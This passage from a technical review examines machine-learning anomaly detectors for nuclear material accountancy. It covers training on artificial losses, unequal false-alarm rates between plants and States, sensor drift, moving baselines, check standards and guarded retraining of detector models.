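Shoman and Honnold caution that F1 is not a detection probability, which is the chance that a loss raises an alarm at all. F1 depends on how many 200-hour windows the model labels correctly. A long loss covers several windows, and one flagged window may be enough for an alarm, so a model with a modest F1 can have a high detection probability.

Very different detectors can also have the same F1. A score of 0.57 could come from a model that flags 40% of the loss windows and no normal ones, or from one that flags every loss window plus one and a half times as many normal ones. An inspector would much prefer the first model if a loss covered many windows, but might need the second if it covered only one.

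F1 also depends on how common losses are in the test data. Suppose a model flags 80% of loss windows and 5% of normal windows. If half the test windows contain a loss, its F1 is 0.86. If only one in fifty does, the same model scores 0.38, because false flags outnumber true ones. The three scenarios may not contain the same number of loss windows, so comparing scores within a column of the table is safer than comparing them across a row.

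The model trained on the easiest loss flagged almost no normal windows, so its near-zero scores of 0.02 and 0.00 must come from missing nearly all the windows with a loss.

The no-loss column uses a different calculation, because F1 for losses is undefined when there are none. The researchers calculated F1 for the normal class instead. Every window in these data is normal, so the precision is 1, and the share of windows $r$ that the model correctly labels as normal follows from the score:

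$$F_1 = \frac{2r}{1+r} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad r = \frac{F_1}{2 - F_1}$$

A score of 0.87 gives $r \approx 0.77$, so the model trained on the hardest loss flagged about 23% of normal windows. A year contains about 44 windows of 200 hours, so a plant with nothing missing would have about ten false flags a year. An inspectorate would probably find that many hard to accept, even though a score of 0.87 looks respectable.

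### Training on artificial losses

Nobody can list every possible loss, so Shoman and Honnold tried training a model on artificial ones. These were meant to stop the model from relying on a few sensors, so they did not have to be realistic. They made five training sets. Two had the same loss at every observed location at once, small in one set and large in the other. Two had a loss of random size and duration at one random location, with a small upper limit in one set and a large upper limit in the other. The fifth had a different random loss at every location at once, and the total did not have to equal one significant quantity.

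| Artificial losses in training | Tested on no loss | Tested on easiest | Tested on intermediate | Tested on hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, small | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Uniform, large | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.03 |
| Random location, small | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| Random location, large | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.06 |
| Random, all locations | 0.87 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.57 |

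None of these models was trained on the three test scenarios, so their scores should be compared with the 0.00 to 0.14 that the earlier models achieved on unseen losses. Most of the new scores are far higher. The model trained on random losses at all locations scored 0.41, 0.60 and 0.57, including the best result on the hardest loss. SHAP analysis showed that this model gave weight to inferred masses at many locations, as the researchers had hoped, but still made little use of temperatures and pressures.

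The models trained directly on each scenario had scored 0.99, 0.95 and 0.80, so switching to training on random losses at all locations would make detection much worse for a known loss and somewhat better for unknown ones. Training on large losses left the model almost unable to find the hardest loss.

Some of the improvement may also come from flagging more windows of every kind. By the same calculation as before, the models trained on the two sets that did best overall (uniform small losses and random losses at all locations) flagged about 20% and 23% of normal windows. The model trained on small losses at random locations did worst, scoring only 0.15, 0.25 and 0.42 even though it flagged about 55% of normal windows. A better comparison would adjust every model to the same false alarm probability and then measure how many losses each one detects.

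The results are good evidence for using varied training data, but they don't show which kind of variety works best. *AI/ML Applications for Nuclear Material and Control at SNL* (Shoman, 2024) describes the work as preliminary and in need of validation. It is also unclear how a model trained this way would perform on a loss that changes the process differently from any of the artificial losses.

### Supervised, unsupervised or both

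The companion project led by Gladen had produced more encouraging results for supervised learning a year earlier. In *Neural Assessment Of Non-destructive Assay For Material Accountancy*, Grimes, Wilson and colleagues (2021) used hundreds of simulated runs of a reprocessing plant, some normal and some with losses. They trained a transformer, a type of neural network that learns which parts of a sequence are relevant to one another, to predict how material moves through the plant. They then looked for deviations from its predictions in runs kept out of training. The method often outperformed Page's test, even though the test used sample results, which are more precise than process readings.

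Testing on held-back runs shows whether a model has simply memorised its training examples, but not whether it can find a new kind of loss, because the held-back runs may contain the same kinds as the training runs. Shoman and Honnold say that the project did not thoroughly study whether models can find new kinds of loss. Their own models also did well on familiar losses, so their results do not contradict this limitation.

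Shoman and Cipiti proposed in 2020 to combine supervised and unsupervised detection. A supervised detector would look for the few high-consequence losses that experts can describe for a plant, and an unsupervised one would cover the rest. This is sensible, but a second detector adds false alarms. If each detector has an independent false alarm probability of 5%, at least one will raise a false alarm 9.75% of the time. Bringing the combined rate back to 5% means reducing each detector's rate to about 2.5%, which raises a one-sided threshold from 1.64 to 1.95 standard deviations. A detector that would catch a given loss 95% of the time at the lower threshold would catch it only 91% of the time at the higher one. That seems a small reduction in sensitivity in exchange for some coverage of unknown losses, provided the unsupervised detector works.

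Unsupervised detectors can also perform unevenly across loss patterns, even though they are not trained on examples of losses. In *Developing Signatures-Based Safeguards for Enrichment Facilities* (2020), Shoman, Honnold and colleagues trained a network to reproduce the normal relationships between pairs of signals. Its largest errors were about 2 for an easy loss and 0.05 for a harder one, compared with 0.0035 in an example of normal operation. The researchers had not yet chosen an alarm threshold, so they could not give detection probabilities.

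More recent results are much better. *Enhancing Nuclear Safeguards with Time Series Sketching-Based Nuclear Material Loss Tracking* (Huang, Evans and colleagues, 2025) tested a method called MALTS on simulated data from a reprocessing plant. MALTS compresses the readings into a running summary, which filters out noise, and uses that summary to predict the next reading. The team trained it on 100 normal runs with 63 channels of data, then tested it on 30 normal runs and 30 runs for each of three losses.

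The performance measure was the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision and recall over all possible alarm thresholds. MALTS scored 1.00 for all three losses at nearly every noise level. At the highest noise level, it scored 0.99 for the third loss, while an LSTM network scored between 0.84 and 0.87. Although lower, the LSTM's scores also varied little across the three losses, unlike those of the supervised models at the centrifuge plant.

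This is some evidence that training only on normal data can avoid dependence on known losses. However, the paper does not specify how much of the noise was systematic error, which matters because Sandia's earlier unsupervised detector failed because of mismatched calibrations. A score of 1.00 means only that some threshold separates losses from normal runs at this simulated plant. An inspectorate would have to choose a threshold in advance, and the right one might differ at another plant.

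### From one plant to the next

In 2021, Shoman and colleagues hypothesized that their reprocessing detector would transfer poorly, even to another PUREX plant, because equipment and layout differ between plants. They did not test this, but there are good reasons to believe it.

A network learns a plant's timing as well as its chemistry. Suppose solution takes 50 hours to travel between two sensors at one plant and 60 hours at another, and the plutonium concentration is changing by 0.1% an hour. A network trained at the first plant would base its predictions at the second on readings taken ten hours too late, so they would be wrong by about 1%. A loss of 8 kg, one significant quantity of plutonium, spread over a month at a large plant shifts the signal by about the same amount. The timing error would therefore look like such a loss, or could hide a real one if the concentration were changing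 in the opposite direction.

The 2021 detector's design, with three regional networks, also followed the layout of one plant. A plant with two smaller evaporators would need a different arrangement and new alarm settings. By contrast, an analyst can use the same formulas for MUF and SITMUF at any plant after replacing the list of measurements and their uncertainties.

Shoman and Honnold note in their slides that the arrangement of centrifuges in an enrichment plant is often classified or proprietary. Their simulation avoids this problem by using only signals from outside the centrifuge halls. They still think that training on artificial losses could require a detailed model of each plant, which might be difficult to create. The available inputs may also differ between plants. In 2022, the Online Enrichment Monitor was highly effective but not widely deployed, so a detector that relied on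 its readings could not run at every plant.

Transfer learning might make it easier to move a detector to a new plant. Huang and colleagues are developing a version of MALTS that a developer could adjust to a new plant with a small amount of local data. They also plan to study how it performs during maintenance and other changes in operation. Their published results cover one simulated plant, so it is still unknown how much local data it would need.

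Some new reactor designs add to the problem because their nuclear material is hard to classify as either items or bulk. A molten salt reactor with liquid fuel, for example, has no separate fuel elements to count. *Use of Machine Learning Models for Molten Salt Reactor Safeguards* describes a simulation based on the Molten Salt Demonstration Reactor. The researchers changed the design's enrichment, fuel feed and fuel cycle length to resemble reactors now under development, then compared the measurements expected with and without plutonium removal.

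Those features are likely to differ between developers' reactors, and each affects what normal measurements look like, so a model trained on one design may be of little use for another. Few molten salt reactors have operated, so developers will have to rely mainly on simulations at first, with few real records to check them against.

Other designs may not need machine learning. In a pebble bed reactor, balls of fuel circulate through the core, and inspectors could monitor them with gamma measurements. Shoman reports that the expected anomalies changed these measurements so much that they were easy to detect. Machine learning performed well but might not have been necessary. A simple limit on the gamma signal would be easier to explain and to apply at another plant.

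### One threshold for two plants

Differences between plants can cause unequal false alarms even if a model's predictions are equally good on average. Suppose a detector gives each plant one score a month. The score follows a normal distribution centred on zero when nothing is missing, with a standard deviation of 1 unit at a quiet plant and 2 units at a noisy one. The developer sets one alarm threshold of 2.5 units for both:

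$$P(\text{false alarm}) = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{2.5}{\sigma}\right)$$

Nothing is missing at either plant, but the quiet plant exceeds the threshold in 0.6% of months and the noisy one in 10.6%. If the months are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 7% at the quiet plant and 74% at the noisy one.

Real losses are also harder to detect at the noisy plant. The table compares the shared threshold with separate thresholds for a loss that raises the score by 4 units.

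| | Quiet plant | Noisy plant |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms, shared threshold of 2.5 | 0.6% | 10.6% |
| Losses detected, shared threshold of 2.5 | 93% | 77% |
| False alarms, separate thresholds of 1.64 and 3.29 | 5% | 5% |
| Losses detected, separate thresholds of 1.64 and 3.29 | 99% | 64% |

With the shared threshold, a flag at the quiet plant is about 150 times as likely when this loss has happened as when nothing is missing. At the noisy plant, it is only about seven times as likely. Inspectors who responded to both flags in the same way would overreact to the noisy plant's flag or underreact to the quiet plant's.

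A developer could easily create this problem by accident, for example by combining equal amounts of data from the two plants and setting a threshold that flags the most extreme 2% of scores, much as the isolation forest's contamination rate does. The threshold would be about 3.5 units, and over 99% of the flags would come from the noisy plant.

Setting a separate threshold for each plant can equalise their false alarm rates, but detection remains unequal, at 99% for the quiet plant and 64% for the noisy one. Thresholds that detect 95% of these losses at both plants would cause false alarms in 36% of months at the noisy plant, against 0.9% at the quiet one. Both rates can be equalised only by improving measurements at the noisy plant, because no choice of thresholds can do so while the noise differs.

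Traditional accountancy has the same limitation. At a 5% false alarm probability, the chance of detecting an 8 kg loss from a single balance is 95% if sigma MUF is 2.4 kg, but about 25% if it is 8.3 kg. Its advantage is that the analyst calculates sigma MUF separately for each plant from stated uncertainties, so the difference is visible from the start.

A learned detector generally needs data to set its threshold. A year of operation gives only 12 monthly scores, and a standard deviation estimated from 12 values has a typical error of about 21%. With errors up to that size, a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms will give between about 2% and 10%. Five years of data would narrow this range to between about 4% and 7%. These figures assume that the months are independent, that the scores follow a normal distribution and that no material was missing.

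Hourly readings would supply many more values, but all the readings from one calibration share the same systematic error. A simulation could supply more calibrations, but someone would have to build it for that plant. A developer who sets thresholds per plant therefore still faces a shortage of plant-specific data, and a new plant would have none.

### Equal treatment of States

Unequal error rates become a political matter when the plants are in different States. The IAEA has to treat States objectively and without discrimination, and its findings carry weight partly because States believe that it does. Parada and colleagues warn that the datasets used to train machine-learning models may be biased. They say this matters for safeguards because the IAEA must ensure that the methods it uses to draw conclusions are technically sound and unbiased.

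They discuss mainly satellite images and text, and do not explain how a detector for accountancy could disadvantage a State. That part of the argument is inferred from other evidence. If detectors raise more false alarms at plants unlike those in their training data, and a few States supply most of those data, then the other States will receive more unjustified questions. No published study appears to have compared a learned detector's error rates between States.

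This could happen with accounting records as well as process readings. Suppose an inspectorate used the Oak Ridge outlier test, and most of the training records came from States where two columns rise and fall together. Another State might group its transactions differently and legitimately produce many records that break this pattern. The test would repeatedly flag them only because the State's bookkeeping is unusual.

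States with few nuclear facilities might be especially likely to have poorly set thresholds, since they contribute few records to a shared model and have little history from which to set their own thresholds. A threshold that is too high for a State's plants is as serious for safeguards as one that is too low, because the detector will miss losses there more often and the State will receive less scrutiny than the IAEA intended.

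The strength of the objection depends on why the flags are unequal. Inspection effort is already unequal, and should be, because a large reprocessing plant needs far more of it than a small store. If a model flags a plant more often because the plant's measurements are poor, the IAEA can give a technical justification for the extra attention. Extra attention is much harder to justify when the model flags a plant more often only because the plant was missing from the training data.

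A flag is only a reason to look more closely, but answering the questions that follow takes an operator's time, and a State that is questioned repeatedly may suspect that the IAEA has singled it out. The IAEA could answer a question about MUF by pointing to particular measurements, but to explain a learned detector's flag it might have to defend a baseline built partly on other States' confidential data, which it could not show.

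### When flags guide inspections

Unequal flags could also affect later versions of a detector through their training data. The 2020 enrichment study by Shoman and colleagues suggests that a model's output could guide targeted follow-on inspections, which is reasonable because inspectors have limited time. The effect on training data is again an inference, and no published safeguards experiment appears to have tested it.

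In the two-plant example, the shared threshold produces about 6 flags at the quiet plant and about 106 at the noisy one over 1,000 months. Suppose inspectors follow up every flag, and one month in five at each plant contains a minor bookkeeping error that only an inspection would reveal. The inspectors would find about 1 error at the quiet plant and 21 at the noisy one, even though errors are equally common at both.

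If a developer then trains a supervised detector on the inspectors' findings and treats every uninspected month as normal, the noisy plant will appear to have about twenty times as many problems as the quiet one. The detector may learn to give high scores to records that resemble the noisy plant's, leading to more inspections there and more errors found. Inspectors who keep returning to one plant may also start to expect trouble there. Nearly all the errors at the quiet plant remain in the records as examples of normal operation, so an unsupervised detector would learn to accept them.

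Setting a threshold for each plant would reduce the imbalance in flags, but the findings would still come only from months that the old detector scored as unusual. The IAEA could correct for this by also inspecting some months chosen at random, just as inspectors already measure a random sample of items. In the example, inspecting 50 random months at each plant would reveal about ten errors at each, enough to show that the plants do not differ much. The developer would need to know which inspections were random and which followed a flag, so the record should include the reason for each inspection. Most random inspections would find nothing, and they would use time that inspectors could have spent on flagged cases.

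## Changes after deployment, monitoring and retraining

A threshold that suits a plant this year may not suit it next year, because instruments age and operators change their procedures while the detector's learned baseline stays as it was when training ended. Machine-learning researchers call this mismatch drift. Drift at a nuclear plant can have different causes, and the wrong remedy can do more harm than leaving the detector alone.

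### Kinds of change

Let $x$ be the detector's inputs, such as tank levels and gamma readings, and $y$ what they indicate, such as the amount of plutonium in a vessel. Their joint distribution describes how often each combination occurs, and it splits into two factors:

$$p(x, y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$$

*Outlook Towards Deployable Continual Learning for Particle Accelerators* (2025) defines data drift as a change in the input distribution, $p(x)$, that leaves the relationship between inputs and outputs, $p(y \mid x)$, unchanged. Concept drift is a change in that relationship. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) calls these virtual drift and real drift, respectively.

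Networks are vulnerable to data drift because they learn the true relationship only where they have examples. They can therefore fail on new inputs even though the physics has not changed.

For a safeguards detector, it helps to divide the changes further, because they call for different remedies.

| Change | What happens | Example | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Values that were rare in training become common | The plant starts processing fuel that has cooled for longer | Add examples to the training data |
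| Meaning of inputs | The same value indicates a different amount | Deposits on a vessel wall add to the gamma signal | Measure the new relationship, then retrain |
| Sensor drift | An instrument's systematic error grows | A flowmeter reads slightly lower each week | Recalibrate |
| Temporary transient | The plant departs from normal and returns | A small leak alters the product until the operator repairs it | Mark the period in the records |
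| New operating state | The plant settles into a different routine | A surge tank has a new usual level after a repair | Retrain on data from the new state |
| Reporting rules | The records change but the plant does not | A State starts to report several small batches as one | Convert the old records to the new format |
| The model | The output changes but the data do not | A software update fills in missing readings differently | Restore the old version and retest |

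Sensor drift changes the meaning of an input, since a reading of 100 units may now correspond to a true value of 101. But it has its own row in the table because the operator can correct it at the source.

A change in reporting rules should be the easiest kind to recognise, since it has an official date and affects every plant under the rules. Changes inside a plant are harder to distinguish from anomalies. *Adaptive Anomaly Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift* (2025) describes a "drift-anomaly ambiguity" that arises while a system moves from one normal pattern to another. The system's data temporarily mix features of both patterns, so it is difficult to tell whether they show a new normal or a real anomaly. At a plant, it is not safe to assume that normal behaviour is stable, as anomaly detection methods often do, or that anomalies are rare or absent, as drift detection methods typically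 do.

How much of the plant a change affects is one clue to its cause. A drifting flowmeter alters its own readings, whereas new fuel alters readings in many places. *Explainable Unsupervised Multi-Anomaly Detection and Temporal Localization in Nuclear Times Series Data* (2025) reports a test in which researchers made one sensor's readings drift gradually and left the others normal. Their model assigns weights to its inputs, and the altered sensor stood out in those weights, slightly at first and clearly only by the end, when the drift was large.

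This clue is less reliable if the plant's control system uses the faulty sensor. The controls then respond to the false readings and change the real process, so other signals change too.

### Sandia's two transients

In 2021, Shoman and colleagues tested their reprocessing detector on two simulated benign transients, checking whether the network's predictions recovered afterwards.

The first transient was temporary and was not meant to create a new baseline. The example given is a vessel leak that slightly changes the product's composition. The prediction error rose during the disturbance, as it should have, because the plant was behaving unusually. But the error did not return to its earlier level afterwards.

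The second transient changed the plant's behaviour permanently, as damaged equipment or a failed sensor might. The error again rose sharply and stayed high. The researchers had largely expected this, because the training data no longer described the plant.

The lasting rise in error after the temporary transient is more surprising. Shoman and colleagues suggest that the plant had undergone a prolonged change. Other effects could keep the error high for a while. A network that uses the previous 200 hours of readings still has disturbed data in its input for about eight days after a disturbance ends. A buffer tank also retains old material, though if each batch replaces half the contents, less than 1% of the original solution remains after seven batches. Both effects fade, so they can't explain a permanent rise. The disturbance may have left a vessel with a different inventory, which would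 mean the plant had unintentionally entered a new operating state.

The experiment is small. The researchers plotted the prediction error for a single isotope and did not measure detection probabilities, although they say the two are strongly correlated. The paper's text and captions are also inconsistent about which plot shows which transient, but the error stays high in both, so this does not affect the main finding.

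A lasting error can cause false alarms or hide losses, depending on its direction. Suppose a simple detector has one normally distributed residual and an alarm threshold of 1.64 standard deviations. If the residual shifts by one standard deviation in the direction of a loss, the false alarm probability rises from 5% to 26%. A shift of the same size in the other direction almost eliminates false alarms, but a loss that the detector used to catch 95% of the time now raises an alarm only 74% of the time. The second case is worse for safeguards because nothing draws attention to it.

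Shoman and colleagues conclude that, after a transient, plants will probably need to retrain the detector while it is in use (online training). They left this for future work, and no published experiment appears to have tried it with an accountancy detector.

### When the baseline follows a faulty sensor

The simplest form of online training is a baseline that moves a little towards each new reading. If $x_t$ is the reading in week $t$, $b_t$ the baseline after that week and $\alpha$ the fraction of the gap that the baseline closes, then

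$$b_t = b_{t-1} + \alpha\,(x_t - b_{t-1})$$

Imagine a process that never changes and a sensor that drifts by $d = 0.02\%$ a week. The gap that the detector sees each week, before it updates the baseline, is

$$g_t = x_t - b_{t-1} = \frac{d}{\alpha}\left[1 - (1-\alpha)^t\right]$$

With a baseline that moves 5% of the way each week, the gap grows much more slowly than the sensor's error.

| Week | Sensor's actual error | Gap from moving baseline |
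|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.26% | 0.19% |
| 26 | 0.52% | 0.29% |
| 52 | 1.04% | 0.37% |
| 104 | 2.08% | 0.40% |

An alarm set at 0.5% does not go off, because the gap between the measurements and the moving baseline levels off at 0.02/0.05 = 0.4%. Comparison with a fixed reference, such as a standard of known value, would show the full error, which would pass 0.5% after 25 weeks. A moving baseline could also hide a slow, real loss of material by adjusting to it.

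When a technician recalibrates the sensor after a year, its readings drop by 1.04%. By then the baseline has risen by 0.69%, so the first correct reading is 0.69% below it. If the alarm responds to low readings as well as high ones, it goes off just after the sensor has been recalibrated and stays on for seven weeks, until the baseline has fallen far enough. Idaho National Laboratory (2024), in slides on monitoring nuclear power plants, includes recalibration among the features of plant data that its tools have to handle, along with sensor drift, missing data and sensors stuck at a constant value.

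A slower baseline makes sensor drift easier to detect but takes longer to adjust to legitimate process changes. If the baseline moves only 1% of the way toward the current reading each week, the gap between them reaches 0.81% after a year and triggers the alarm. But after a legitimate process change, this baseline takes 69 weeks to get halfway to the new level, compared with 14 weeks at 5%. No single speed suits both cases, because the readings alone don't show whether the sensor or the process has changed.

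Researchers at Tsinghua University describe a similar effect in *Online Anomaly Detection for Nuclear Power Plants via Hybrid Concept Drift* (2025). They used a simulator of the HTR-PM600, a Chinese gas-cooled reactor design, and made a helium flow sensor's readings drift, starting at 120 seconds. The control system responded to the false readings by slowing the circulator, so the real flow fell. An ordinary alarm came at 560 seconds, and the reactor tripped at 1,050 seconds.

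The Tsinghua detector includes a Kalman filter, which predicts each reading from earlier ones. Its predictions stayed close to the faulty readings even as those readings drifted from the true flow. The paper presents this close match as a strength, since other parts of the detector use the predictions as input. It would be a serious weakness in a detector that relied on residuals, because the residuals would stay small as the sensor's error grew.

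The Tsinghua detector still caught the fault by comparing older readings with newer ones and tracking changes in the signal's slope. It flagged 14 points of change, several of them well before the ordinary alarm. In a second simulation, an operator wrongly raised the circulator speed in nine steps, and the detector flagged 20 points. Its flags therefore indicate that something has changed, but not whether the cause is a bad sensor or a human mistake. The fault developed in about 15 minutes, so the result provides little evidence of how the detector would perform on an instrument that drifts for a year.

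### Monitoring when nobody knows the true answer

An inspectorate almost never learns for certain whether material was missing in a given month, so it cannot measure a detector's error rates in use. A bank that uses a model to predict loan defaults can do this by comparing the predictions with what borrowers do.

Anderson, Stewart and colleagues (2023), in *Testing and Evaluation of Data Analytic Approaches for Nonproliferation*, describe monitoring after deployment as a "nascent" field. They suggest tracking the distribution of a model's predicted probabilities and rechecking its calibration, meaning whether events predicted with a 10% probability happen about 10% of the time. The distribution is easy to track, but rechecking calibration requires known outcomes, and there are hardly any for losses of nuclear material. Monitoring an accountancy detector must therefore rely on several kinds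 of indirect evidence.

#### Comparing old and new inputs

A program can test whether recent inputs come from the same distribution as earlier ones, without knowing whether anything was missing. ADWIN, a common method that the Tsinghua detector builds on, divides a window of readings in two and compares the averages. In the version that the Tsinghua researchers give, it reports a change if

$$|\bar{x}_0 - \bar{x}_1| > \sqrt{\frac{1}{2m}\ln\frac{4N}{\delta}}, \qquad m = \frac{n_0\,n_1}{n_0 + n_1}$$

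Here $n_0$ and $n_1$ are the numbers of readings in the two parts, $N$ is their total, and $\delta$ controls the test's false-alarm rate. The formula applies to a signal scaled from 0 to 1.

Such a test works well for large changes and poorly for small ones. For a sensor whose readings range from 95 to 105 units, with 500 hourly readings in each part and $\delta$ at 0.05, the averages must differ by 15% of the range, or 1.5 units, before the test reports a change. The sensor that drifts 0.02% a week is only about 1 unit off after a year. Detecting that drift would require a window of about 54 weeks, and the process would have to stay the same throughout. The formula is conservative because it assumes only the signal's range, so a test designed for a particular instrument could be more sensitive.

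On artificial data with both sudden and gradual changes, the Tsinghua detector had an F1 score of 1.0, compared with 0.40 for ADWIN alone. The paper gives the number of changes as ten in one passage and eight in another, so the perfect score should be read with some caution.

Even a sensitive test cannot show whether a change matters. It will flag a new type of fuel that the network handles well. It can also miss a change in what the inputs mean, if their values stay in the usual range.

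#### Charting residuals and alarms

A control chart plots a quantity over time, with limits that it should rarely cross in normal operation. A chart of residuals shows when the network's predictions no longer fit the plant, whatever the cause. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026) warns that methods based on prediction error often detect drift late, especially if it is gradual, because the error may rise only after the data have changed. If the baseline moves with a faulty sensor, the chart may never show the fault.

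Alarm rates are easy to record, but they provide little information over short periods. If a detector has a 5% false alarm probability each month and the months are independent, three or more alarms in a year would occur by chance only about 2% of the time, so that many would be a good reason to look for drift. An unusually low alarm rate is much harder to detect. When no material is missing, a working detector has a 54% chance of raising no alarms in a year, so a year without alarms is not enough to tell whether it has stopped working. It would take nearly five years without an alarm for the absence of alarms alone to be suspicious at the 5% level.

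Charting the hourly classifications behind the alarms is better. Sandia's isolation forest should label about 130 hours of a normal year as off-normal. If the count fell to 40 a year, an analyst would have reason to investigate within months, but would need to allow for the way these hours can cluster.

An analyst can also check whether the model still relies on sensible features of the data, but an explanation can highlight the expected features even when the prediction makes no sense. Anderson and colleagues describe an image model that classified spectrograms (pictures of how a signal's frequencies change over time). Its explanations sometimes highlighted the vertical stripes that experts expected, but the model labelled the image "curtains", a category left over from its original training.

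#### Check standards

The most direct way to find sensor drift is to measure a standard, whose value is already known. US accountancy rules have required this for decades. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Measurements and measurement control* requires plants to keep measuring standards, to use standards that resemble the material in the process, and to recalibrate after any significant change to a measurement system. Plants must also keep control charts with limits at significance levels of 0.05 and 0.001. They must promptly investigate any result that crosses the 0.05 limit. If a result crosses the 0.001 limit, they must stop using the instrument for accountancy until it is back under control.

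For normally distributed errors, the two limits lie 1.96 and 3.29 standard deviations from the expected value. If the drifting sensor has a random error of 0.2% and measures a standard once a week, the limits are at 0.39% and 0.66%. The sensor's bias reaches the inner limit in week 20 and the outer limit in week 33, though random error may well push a reading across sooner. An unbiased sensor would cross the inner limit two or three times a year by chance.

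Check standards cannot reveal a change in the process or the model, and they require access to the instrument. A technician can put a standard weight on a scale, but cannot easily put a standard solution in front of a gamma detector that monitors a shielded evaporator. The cheap process sensors that make learned detectors attractive may therefore lack regular checks.

Recalibration records show how far each instrument had drifted since its last calibration. A developer who knows that a sensor was 1.04% off after a year can correct the stored readings before retraining. This works better than predicting the error in advance. *Not all those who drift are lost* (2025), a study of sensors for connected devices, used only earlier calibrations to correct readings until the next one. For three of the four sensors, this was no better than keeping the last calibration. For the fourth, it reduced the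 mean squared error by 30% on average, and by more when calibrations were closer together. Correcting old readings was easier because the researchers could also use the calibration that came afterwards.

#### Known test cases and the Idaho proposal

The developer can detect changes to the model itself by keeping a file of normal data and simulated losses, along with the scores the approved model gave them, and running the file through the detector each week. If the scores differ, someone has altered the model, its settings or the software around it. The file cannot reveal drift at the plant because its contents never change. Adding simulated losses to a copy of the plant's current readings would partly address this by showing whether the detector still responds under present conditions.

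Schanfein and Rynes (2022), of Idaho National Laboratory, propose a related check in *Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning and Trust*. They are concerned that the IAEA may come to depend on data streams that AI systems generate at remote sites, which an attacker could manipulate on their way to inspectors. Their project uses what they call a simple programming method to test an algorithm's decision-making, so that users can verify over time that the algorithm works properly and its data are authentic. They intend it as a blueprint for designers and users.

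Repeating such a test could also expose an accidental change, such as one from a bad software update. It would be much less useful against drift, because an algorithm can work as designed and send authentic results while its baseline is years out of date. The abstract includes no test results, so the proposal is better treated as an idea about trust in remote data than as a proven monitoring method.

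#### Comparison with the material balance

The conventional material balance can be used to check the learned detector because it does not depend on the detector's baseline. If the detector flags one part of the plant for three months while the SITMUF values remain ordinary, drift becomes a more likely explanation, although the balance can also miss a loss.

The balance can also expose some sensor faults. If the drifting sensor measures the monthly flow of 833 kg of plutonium and all the other measurements are correct, its 1.04% error after a year would shift MUF by about 8.7 kg. With a sigma MUF of 2.4 kg, the alarm threshold is 3.9 kg, which the error would exceed after about 24 weeks. Page's test might respond earlier.

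If the sensor does not contribute to the balance, its error will not appear there. If the same faulty sensor feeds both methods, they may agree and both be wrong. Balances are also infrequent, so a comparison may take months to reveal a problem.

### Deciding when to retrain

*Slack More, Predict Better* (2026), a paper on industrial sensors outside the nuclear field, describes two common retraining policies. In periodic retraining, the developer updates the model on a schedule, such as daily or weekly. In triggered retraining, the developer updates it after a sign of drift, such as a monitoring measure staying above a limit for several windows in a row. The best policy depends partly on how quickly the process drifts and when technicians service the sensors.

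Neither periodic nor triggered retraining transfers directly to accountancy. Periodic retraining would work like the moving baseline, with the model learning from whatever had happened since the last update. Triggered retraining would respond to a sustained rise in residuals, which is also what the detector is meant to detect. Somebody has to explain the rise before the new data can be treated as normal. If a sensor caused it, the operator should recalibrate the sensor and the developer should correct or remove the affected readings.

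In the US Code of Federal Regulations, *Quality assurance and accounting requirements* covers plants with larger quantities of material. It allows them to combine calibration and error data from earlier balance periods with current data only if their measurement systems are in statistical control. A developer could apply the same test to training data and accept a period only if check standards stayed within their limits and the balances closed normally.

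The shortage of data also makes it hard to retrain a model after a lasting change, because a plant that has just entered a new operating state has no data from it. Collecting enough real data could take years. The developer could instead adjust the simulation to match the new state, but would then have to show that the adjustment was right.

A retrained network also needs new alarm settings. If its residuals have a standard deviation 20% larger than before, a threshold that used to give a 5% false alarm rate will now give 8.6%. In Sandia's design, this means retraining the isolation forest whenever the networks change.

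### An experiment with guarded updates

Lim, Lee and Bang (2026) report the most detailed recent test of retraining on data from nuclear equipment in *Validation-Gated Multi-Agent Governance for Online Adaptation of Thermal-Hydraulic Surrogate Models*. They used measurements from a laboratory loop with the main components of a pressurised-water reactor. Their network took 60 seconds of data from 105 channels and forecast 77 quantities, such as temperatures, pressures and flows, for the next ten seconds.

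The researchers trained the network on normal operation, a power reduction and a station blackout, then ran it on two experiments unlike the training data. In one, a heat pipe removed heat by a new route, and in the other, power and flow followed an unfamiliar schedule. Without any updates, the network had an average error of 7.06 on these experiments, compared with 2.91 on the original data. These figures average over channels with different units, so only the comparison between them is meaningful. The network had an advantage on the original data because it had trained on them, but the increase is still large.

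Updating the model within strict limits helped. The current model, called the champion, continued to make the forecasts while candidate replacements, called challengers, trained on a mixture of new and old data. A challenger could replace the champion only if it reduced the average error without making large errors worse or more frequent. After each update, a waiting period allowed its effect to become visible before the next one.

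With fixed rules alone, the average error fell to 6.54. It fell to 5.72 when a group of language-model agents also reviewed every step and recommended which models to try, although the fixed rules still determined the final decision. Regular background retraining without this review gave an average error of 6.96. The study included two experiments, with three training runs for each, and the uncertainty ranges of the update methods overlapped. The results therefore support guarded updating over no updating, but they don't establish which update method is best.

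The researchers also retested the final models on the original data, because training a network on new conditions can make it less accurate on old ones. The average error on that data fell from 2.91 to 1.96, although it rose for some channels. An accountancy detector would need the same retest, since a plant may return to an earlier fuel or routine.

The safeguards problem is harder because the readings used to judge a model may themselves be wrong. Lim and colleagues judged a challenger by how well it forecast the sensors' readings, which they could check within seconds. If a sensor is faulty, a challenger that has learned the fault will forecast its readings better than one that has not, and may be selected for that reason. Retesting on data from before the fault offers some protection. Lim and colleagues warn that aggressive online learning can amplify sensor faults. They left channels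 they knew to be unreliable out of the forecasts, but an operator cannot do this for a fault that nobody has found.

### Approving, undoing and suspending a model

Every retraining produces a new detector with its own error rates. If an inspector asks two years later why the detector flagged a particular week, the answer depends on which version was running. The operator or inspectorate needs to keep every version of the network, the alarm settings and the code that prepares the data, together with a record of the training data and the sensors' calibrations. Each flag should be labelled with the version of the detector that raised it.

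In its general guidance on AI, NIST, the US standards institute, suggests that organisations document how they will monitor a system's performance after deployment and what they have done to improve its data. The IAEA's 2025 workshop recommended documentation and quality checks of AI outputs throughout their lifecycle, but did not propose specific tests for drift.

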